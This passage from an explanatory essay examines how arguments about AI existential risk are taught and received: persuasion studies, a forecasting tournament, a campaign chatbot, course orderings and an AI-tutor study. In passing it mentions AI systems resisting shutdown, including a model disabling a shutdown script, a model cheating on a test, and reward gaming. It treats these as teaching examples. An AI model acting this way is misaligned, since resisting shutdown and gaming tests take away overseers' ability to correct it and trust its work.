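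*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), an older pilot study, found similar complaints. In it, 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences worked through about three and a half hours of introductory material. They rated eight pieces on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them, and how informative they found them. They preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers, rating Jacob Steinhardt's posts highest and Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI lowest. Steinhardt's posts contrast an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from the faults of existing systems, with a philosophical one, which starts from thought experiments about very advanced systems. The researchers repeatedly criticized the material for being philosophical or speculative, dwelling on fears, and lacking empirical evidence.

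Carlsmith's argument uses five background concepts, so researchers who lacked them might well have disliked the talk. But the talk was also among the most direct arguments for existential risk in the set, and people tend to dislike arguments for conclusions they reject. Everyone read the pieces in the same order with the authors' names attached, which could also have affected the ratings. Gates and Burns didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. The study also predates ChatGPT, and a researcher who wanted empirical evidence in 2022 could find much more today.

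### Eight weeks of argument

If people need more than a few minutes or hours to learn the missing background, longer contact with those who disagree with them should help. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other two sceptics and everyone in the concerned group had expertise in AI or its risks. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

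| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Afterwards, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The concerned group's estimates fell slightly, but not mainly because of the sceptics' reasoning. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

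The organizers found moderate evidence that the groups understood each other, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. That is a fair test of whether someone has followed an argument, although people can summarize reasoning that they can't apply to a new case. But 80 hours is also far more teaching than any lecture could provide, so missing concepts are a poor explanation for the disagreement of these sceptics, at least.

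The groups disagreed about premises, including how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the example of the large animals that died out when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting, a view someone can hold while understanding every step.

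The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. In one illustration, a concerned person starts at 25 percent and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some reassuring event will happen. If it happens, the estimate drops to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the starting figure:

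0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

One of the best cruxes found was whether evaluators would judge AI systems capable of operating on their own, including avoiding shutdown. The organizers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

Some of the gap came from the definition of catastrophe, which included only human extinction or a collapse so deep that, for example, fewer than a million people were left for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI wouldn't count, though it would meet the definition of disempowerment used here. When the question covered a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned. Both groups were small, and the organizers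 had chosen them because they disagreed, so neither represents a wider population. AI has also changed so much since early 2023 that the same people might give very different numbers now.

### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike a talk or an article, a conversation can reveal what a particular person is missing. Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, built a chatbot on this principle that asks people why they don't expect AI to kill everyone, then tries to supply the information they lack. Samin (2025) reports in *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* that 24 people rated its replies an average of 4.46 and a median of 5 on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a fundraising page for the project, describes such ratings as users moving "nearly halfway" to a complete change of mind.

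The ratings don't show whether people changed their minds, because the question was how helpful the reply had been. Someone who found the reply fairly clear but kept their opinion might choose 5, and one person who gave it a zero was already convinced. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Samin acknowledged that people who leave a rating may not be typical. A forum user complained there that the chatbot had cited a survey figure and a passage that didn't exist. Samin answered that the chatbot rarely has to discuss surveys and that most of its conversations are about the arguments themselves.

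Another commenter asked whether the same method could persuade people of something false, such as that vaccines are dangerous. Samin said the chatbot works because its arguments are valid, but also that its instructions are private because someone might adapt them to argue for anything. If that worry is realistic, a change of mind after talking to a chatbot is weak evidence that the person has understood a good argument.

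Experiments on other subjects have better designs. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people talked with a human persuader, with an AI persuader, or with an AI about a neutral topic. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment on conspiracy theories about an assassination attempt. Half the participants discussed the evidence with an AI, a quarter read fixed information, and a quarter debated with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. If discussing the evidence changes more minds than reading fixed information does, tailoring or interaction must account for the difference. The same design could show whether Samin's chatbot changes more minds than a good leaflet does.

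People also respond to what they think a speaker is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with the same persuasive chatbot about a policy issue. Telling them that it was an AI made no meaningful difference to how much it influenced them, but telling them that it had instructions to persuade them reduced its influence. The same content may therefore change more minds when it is presented as neutral teaching than when it is presented as open argument, and any experiment that compares the two has to make their purpose equally clear.

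Even a sound experiment may overstate how much arguments change people's views outside it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an eight-week trial with 3,160 participants. Some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, which had little effect on their views. In ordinary use, people decide what to talk about, and a chatbot can't make them sit through an argument. Experiments on AI risk mostly pay people to read an argument or recruit them from an audience that came to hear it.

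### The missing experiment

The studies that gave people arguments about AI risk differ a good deal in what they can establish.

| Study | Comparison group | What it measured | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | None | Probability, before and after | Whether answers changed over the event |
| AI Impacts | Text about music | Probability, before and after | Whether an argument does more than an irrelevant text |
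| Hoes and Gilardi | No headlines | Ratings of AI's effects | Whether headlines alone change the answers |
| Wilson | Other texts on AI risk | Change that readers reported | Which text readers say worried them most |
| Field | Article without AGI or extinction | Agreement, before and after | Whether a short reading has a large effect on experts |
| Gates and Burns | None | Liking, agreement, informativeness | Which texts researchers prefer |
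| Forecasting Research Institute | None | Probability, before and after | Whether long discussion ends the disagreement |

None of these experiments tested whether participants could apply the argument to a new case, and none randomly gave some people the concepts and others an equally long text without them. An experiment that did both could test the missing-concepts explanation directly.

Half the participants would spend, say, 20 minutes learning the concepts of a proxy, optimization, a thin aim and instrumental convergence. The examples would come from schools, route planners and tax returns, not from AI, so that the lesson wasn't already an argument for the conclusion. These participants would then read the five-sentence argument. The other half would spend the same total time on a plain version of the argument, with more examples and expert quotations but no explanation of the concepts.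 Believers and sceptics would have to approve both texts in advance. Counterarguments had a strong effect in the AI Impacts poll, so both groups should see the same ones or none.

The researchers would measure comprehension and acceptance separately. To test comprehension, they could ask what the argument implies in problems like the earlier ones about the AIs that count birds and sort a photograph. Markers wouldn't know which text a participant had read or what the participant believed. To measure acceptance, the researchers would ask participants for a probability for each premise and for the conclusion. Asking before participants read the text may encourage them to repeat the same numbers later, so some should answer only after reading. Everyone should answer again after several months.

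The experiment would need to be much larger than most of those in the table. Suppose the lesson raises the share of people who understand the argument from 30 to 70 percent, while the plain text leaves it at 30. Suppose also that understanding raises a person's estimate by 10 points on average, and that the two texts are otherwise equally persuasive. The difference between the groups is then only

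(0.70 − 0.30) × 10 = 4 points.

If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level requires about

15.7 × 25² / 4² ≈ 613 people per group.

Field had about 22 people per passage. Using each person's earlier estimate as a baseline could reduce the number to a little over 200, if earlier and later estimates correlate at 0.8. The researchers would also have to count everyone they assigned to a text, including those who gave up. A lesson on concepts takes more effort than a plain argument, and if bored sceptics left it early, the lesson would seem more persuasive than it was.

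If the lesson improved both comprehension and acceptance, that would be the first direct evidence for the missing-concepts explanation. If people understood the argument much better but believed it no more, most of them would have some other reason for not accepting it. If the plain text raised acceptance as much as the lesson did without improving comprehension, people would be responding to something else, such as the experts' reputations.

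Even the first of these results would be open to doubt, because choosing which concepts to teach is itself a way of steering people. A third group could learn concepts that sceptics think believers lack, such as general equilibrium or how forecasters use the frequency of similar past events, and then read the same five sentences. If this group also understood the argument better but came to believe it less, we would know that background knowledge affects what people conclude, but not that the people who reject the argument are the ones who lack it.

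## The order in which the ideas are taught

People who teach AI safety differ widely in which concepts they include and in what order. Some begin with human reasoning, some with what AI systems can do, and others with the disasters those systems might cause. The order matters most for people who stop early, since they will judge the argument by what they learned first.

### Where introductions begin

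Yudkowsky's Sequences take the longest to reach the argument about AI risk. These several hundred essays appeared on blogs, mostly between 2006 and 2009. A 2015 book edition, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, rearranged them by theme into six parts. The first two parts are about evidence, bias and changing one's mind, and include the essay on inferential distance. Natural selection and optimization come in the third part, and human values in the fifth. This order makes sense if people have to learn to reason well before they can think clearly about AI. But a reader who only wants to know why AI might be dangerous has to read hundreds of pages first.

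*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, reaches its main argument much sooner. Chapter 1 covers what intelligence is, whether machines could have more of it than people, and whether it has a ceiling, according to the book's online supplement (*Resources for Chapter 1*). Chapter 2, "Grown, Not Crafted", explains training (*Resources for Chapter 2*). Chapters 3 and 4 explain how AI systems could come to want things and why those wouldn't be the things developers trained them for. No chapter is about probability or decision theory.

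Textbooks postpone explaining why an AI might pursue the wrong goal. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) starts with capabilities, then covers risks, strategies, governance and evaluations. The risks chapter briefly introduces power-seeking and reward gaming, but the book doesn't fully explain why it is hard to tell AI systems what people want until the sixth of its nine chapters. The seventh explains what it means for an AI to have a goal and how it could learn the wrong one.

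*AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a Center for AI Safety textbook by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, begins with catastrophes. In the print edition, titled *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, malicious use, an AI race and organizational risks come before "rogue AIs". The second chapter covers machine learning, and the third covers proxies more fully. The book also teaches game theory and complex systems, which may help readers work out how companies and governments would respond to more capable AI.

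BlueDot Impact, which has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, teaches strategy first. Its *AGI Strategy* course starts with what future participants want, then covers the race to build advanced AI and the causes of progress. Participants then choose among four threats: concentrated power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. The fourth unit covers defences. None of the four unit titles includes goals, proxies or instrumental convergence, although the readings may cover them. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria praises the course's focus on incentives and failures of coordination.

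*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* describes the course's predecessor, which had a different audience. The organizers expected it to be most useful to people with technical backgrounds. Technical material now has its own course, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. Two hours of preparation on how AI works is enough to take it, but BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy first. Someone who follows this advice learns about the race and the possible harms before studying why AI systems are hard to control. *The Future of AI Course* describes a two-hour course for newcomers that lists how today's systems work first and the risks later.

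AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site, so readers can start with whatever puzzles them. Its answer to *What is instrumental convergence?* distinguishes final goals from means with an example that readers can follow without knowing about expected utility. In the example, a person gives to charity but would stop if the donations weren't helping anyone.

| Introduction | Opens with | Where it explains unintended aims |
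|---|---|---|
| The Sequences, 2015 edition | Evidence and bias | From the third of six parts |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Intelligence | Chapters 3 and 4 of 14 |
| Grey and colleagues | Capabilities | Briefly in chapter 2, fully in chapters 6 and 7 |
| Center for AI Safety | Catastrophic risks | End of chapter 1, then chapter 3 |
| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy | Hopes for the future and the AI race | Not in the titles of the first four units |
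| AISafety.info | The reader's own question | Whenever the reader asks |

The figures these projects publish are weak evidence of which order works best. Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, a fundraising page for the Atlas, reports that over 400 students have used the book, and that they rated newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and older ones 3.7. Students said that connections between concepts helped them most, and the early chapters had too few. The Atlas team responded by improving the explanations. They kept the opening order, which also went from capabilities to risks in an earlier plan on Manifund. The ratings also don't measure understanding, since a student can enjoy a chapter and still misunderstand it.

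BlueDot Impact advertises that 25 percent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but this doesn't measure what they understood or believed. Nobody seems to have tested readers of the Sequences, AISafety.info or the 2025 book on the concepts. The Harvard survey measured the beliefs of people who had heard a talk. None of these figures compares people who learned the same material in different orders.

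### Arbital's stated prerequisites

Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky and a programmer started in 2015, was an attempt to teach each reader the concepts in a different order. Writers could mark what each page taught and what it required, and the site recorded whether each reader knew a concept, didn't know it or wanted to learn it.

Arbital built a reading list by working backwards from the page the reader wanted. Suppose a reader understands optimization and wants to learn why a system's goals can differ from its training target. On the seven-item map, that requires understanding goal-directed agents and proxy failure, both of which require optimization. The list would therefore contain the pages on those two concepts, in either order, followed by the page the reader wanted. If several pages taught the same concept, the program chose the one with the fewest requirements, other things being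 equal. It would therefore tend to choose a page about reward gaming over one about evolution, because the evolution page would have to require some biology. If two pages required each other, the program broke the circle arbitrarily.

The program also assumed that people learned what they read. When a reader finished a page, Arbital recorded that they knew the concepts it taught. Someone could read about instrumental convergence, still think it meant a survival instinct, and go on to a page that relied on the concept.

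Stated prerequisites can leave out concepts that the authors don't realize they are assuming. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* begins with a traveller who finds huge metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can infer that somebody built them for a purpose without knowing which, because moving materials and energy efficiently helps with so many purposes. Anyone can follow this example, but many readers would be lost when the page later defines the thesis using utility functions and expected utility, which it doesn't teach. Under that definition, a strategy is convergent if, given a large collection of short computer programs that each score outcomes, it seems best for at least 90 percent of them.

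The project ended in 2017. In *Arbital postmortem*, Yudkowsky's co-founder recalls that the team spent too long getting about 30 pages to work together and couldn't find enough writers. Explanations that have to make sense in many different orders are very hard to write. Readers loved a guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, but the team couldn't tell whether readers liked the tailored format or just Yudkowsky's writing.

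*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that the old pages keep their prerequisites, but new pages can't use the feature. The LessWrong team also put 38 of the pages in a fixed order, guided by its own taste and feedback from paid test readers. In this list, which appears in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, instrumental convergence comes second, failures that appear when a system moves from training to use come third, orthogonality comes fourth, and the claim that highly optimized agents look coherent comes 26th. The team says that readers who start at the top won't miss any major prerequisites, so it evidently thought they could understand instrumental convergence without studying coherence first.

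### What an AI tutor would need

A language model could in principle do what Arbital tried to do, and write the explanations as well. In September 2026, Steiner and Hochweber tested whether models can choose a learner's next step. They used four small sets of tasks on linear functions from Swiss secondary schools, with 23 tasks and 50 possible knowledge states in total. They gave six models the list of tasks a pupil had mastered and asked for exactly the tasks the pupil was ready for, a set called the outer fringe, collecting 2,400 responses.

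| What the model received | Responses exactly right |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tasks | 61.3% |
| Descriptions, with an instruction to work out the prerequisites | 62.8% |
| Descriptions and the prerequisites | 96.3% |
| Descriptions and every possible knowledge state | 98.2% |

The 61.3 percent figure slightly overstates how well the models did. In four of the 50 states, the pupil had mastered everything and the right answer was that nothing remained, which the models always got right. Without those states, the figure is 58 percent. Asking models to work out the prerequisites themselves didn't clearly help, and scores on the slope tasks fell from 36 to 26 percent. Listing the same tasks in a different order changed the answer in about one in seven pairs of responses, though some of that may be random variation.

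A wrong answer here is one that disagrees with a particular curriculum. Some of the prerequisites come from the mathematics, but others may only reflect the order in which these schools teach, so a model could have proposed a different order that works just as well. AI risk has no agreed curriculum, so a tutor that has only descriptions of the concepts would invent its own map of prerequisites, and nobody could calculate how often its advice was right.

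Giving the tutor a map doesn't solve this problem. Models that follow a supplied map 96 percent of the time would presumably follow a believer's or a sceptic's map about equally well. Someone who thinks general equilibrium is essential could add it before "full argument", and the tutor would then hold learners back until they had mastered it. Learners should therefore be able to see the map and dispute its links. Once a map exists, an ordinary program can work out the next steps without mistakes, so the language model only has to explain them.

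No pupils took part in the study, so it did not measure whether anyone learned anything. A permissible step may not be the best one for a bored or confused learner. The test also left out concepts that people can reach by either of two routes, such as learned goals.

### Starting points for four audiences

The table applies the seven-item map to four audiences. Its entries are based on reasoning and haven't been tested, and many people in each profession won't fit them.

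| Audience | Probably has | Familiar idea that may mislead | Start with | Next two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researcher | Optimization, proxy failure | A model that fails in new conditions just performs badly | Goal-directed agent | Learned goals, then instrumental convergence |
| Economist | Optimization, agents, proxy failure, orthogonality | Rewards work like wages | Learned goals | Instrumental convergence, then the full argument |
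| Biologist | Optimization, in the form of natural selection | Self-protection comes from an evolved instinct | Goal-directed agent | Instrumental convergence, then proxy failure |
| Legislator | Part of proxy failure | Programmers write the rules that an AI follows | Optimization | Proxy failure, then goal-directed agent |

A machine learning researcher doesn't need a lecture on gradient descent. This reader also expects a model to make errors on unfamiliar data, but the agent that ran past the coin kept its skill at running and jumping on the new levels, even though the intended goal didn't carry over. Grey and colleagues treat whether skills carry over and whether goals do as separate questions, and the researcher needs the thin concept of an aim to separate them.

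Economists are used to agents with all sorts of preferences, so orthogonality should seem obvious to them. But they usually take an agent's preferences as given. A bonus changes what a salesman does without necessarily changing what he wants, whereas a reward in training changes the system itself. An economist who misses this may think that developers only have to set the right incentives.

Instrumental convergence should then be easy for an economist, who knows that money helps with most goals, but the comparison with money may suggest that a powerful AI would get what it needs by trading. Arbital points out that a strategy can be useful without being convergent. A $20,000 plane ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but they wouldn't buy it if another seller charged $400. Similarly, trading and respecting property would be convergent only if no other strategy served most goals better.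 The economist may reply that rivals and governments will keep trade the better option, which would be an objection to a premise of the argument.

Biologists, unlike most people, already know that selection has no purpose. But they study animals whose drives to survive and explore evolved because they helped spread genes, so they might infer that an AI that nobody selected for survival won't protect itself. Arbital answers a similar inference with the example of airline passengers, who all have tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. Likewise, an AI could protect itself because doing so helps it reach another goal. A biologist may also need help with proxies, because natural selection has no goal that fitness could stand in for. Dog breeding is a closer comparison, since a breeder can select for a trait and get something else.

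A legislator has probably seen a public service meet its targets and get worse. They still need to learn that this can happen without anyone cheating on purpose, because a search for high scores will find the loopholes anyway. Someone who believes that programmers write an AI's rules will naturally propose banning the bad ones, so the legislator also needs to know that training produces behaviour nobody wrote down.

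After three steps, a legislator has learned only what an agent is and has not yet reached instrumental convergence. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* course takes around 40 hours, which few legislators can spare. So someone with one hour to brief a legislator should say which parts of the argument the legislator is taking on trust, and who disputes them.

Before using any of these routes, a teacher should ask a question or two to find out what the student already knows. For example, if an economist can already explain why a system might learn something other than what its score rewards, the lesson can start with instrumental convergence.

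### Persuading people or helping them judge

A campaigner wants listeners to accept the conclusion, while a teacher may want them to be able to judge whether it is true. The same lesson often serves both purposes, since a confused listener can neither accept the reasoning nor assess it. The purposes conflict when a listener finds a good objection, because the teacher would count that as progress even though it would set the campaigner back.

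Courses also differ in their intended audience. BlueDot Impact describes readers of its AGI Strategy page as people who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan", so finding that most graduates were worried about AI would hardly show that the course had persuaded them. Participants in the governance course are asked to come ready to "defend and revise your views", which is closer to teaching judgement.

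The argument for starting with observed behaviour is that people can check it. Machine learning researchers have complained that introductions were speculative, and a documented case of a model cheating on a test answers that complaint. Teachers had less choice in 2016, when, according to Arbital, machine learning systems didn't seem advanced enough to show instrumental convergence. Examples also require few concepts, which suits legislators. At least one student who reviewed the Atlas liked having real cases next to the ideas.

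But an example doesn't explain why the behaviour happened. People who hear that a model disabled a shutdown script may still attribute it to fear. Teachers also tend to pick the most striking cases, which can persuade listeners that the behaviour is common without showing how often it happens.

Starting from theory helps with both problems. A listener who understands why an AI might resist shutdown can work out which systems would have no reason to. But a neat theory can seem to predict more than it does. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. Ranking options by how much power they give sometimes requires knowing the agent's goals. For example, a ship gives more power than a laboratory to someone who wants to explore the Pacific, but less to someone who wants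 to cure malaria. The claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, so a listener who applies it equally to a customer service bot overestimates what it can predict.

The best order for teaching judgement is probably to describe a case, ask for possible explanations, teach the concept, and then present a new case in which the explanations lead to different predictions. After the shutdown script case, for example, the teacher could use Bostrom's case and ask whether the model would resist being replaced by an identical copy. Nobody has tested this order for teaching AI risk, and a campaigner who mainly wants to persuade might prefer to stop after the first case.

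Objections can be taught alongside each concept or in a separate chapter at the end. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* is an example of the first arrangement, with readers' comments below the explanation. One of the page's arguments is that the space of possible minds is so large that it must contain minds with almost any goal. One commenter compares this to claiming that some integer must have two prime factorizations because there are so many integers. The reply is that this is the weakest of six arguments, meant to shake the assumption that every AI would want the same things. A learner who reads the objection and the reply together can see how much that argument can support.

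Another commenter, apparently Paul Christiano, suggests that some goals might make a system slightly less efficient, and estimates how much this would matter. Suppose two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. If productivity typically varies by a factor of two through luck, a project with a 5 percent disadvantage still wins about 48 percent of the time. Orthogonality could therefore be slightly wrong without weakening the argument much. Readers would struggle to learn this if the objections were listed at the back of a book, far from the definition they concern.

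Teaching objections early takes time, and a beginner who hears one before understanding the concept may remember only that experts disagree. For instance, Müller and Cannon's objection that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses is clear only to someone who knows which sense orthogonality requires. The order also matters, since most readers in the AI Impacts poll who saw counterarguments last lowered their estimates. A course that follows every objection with a rebuttal may raise them instead, particularly if believers wrote both. A course meant to develop judgement could have sceptics write the objections and let learners answer them before reading anyone else's reply.
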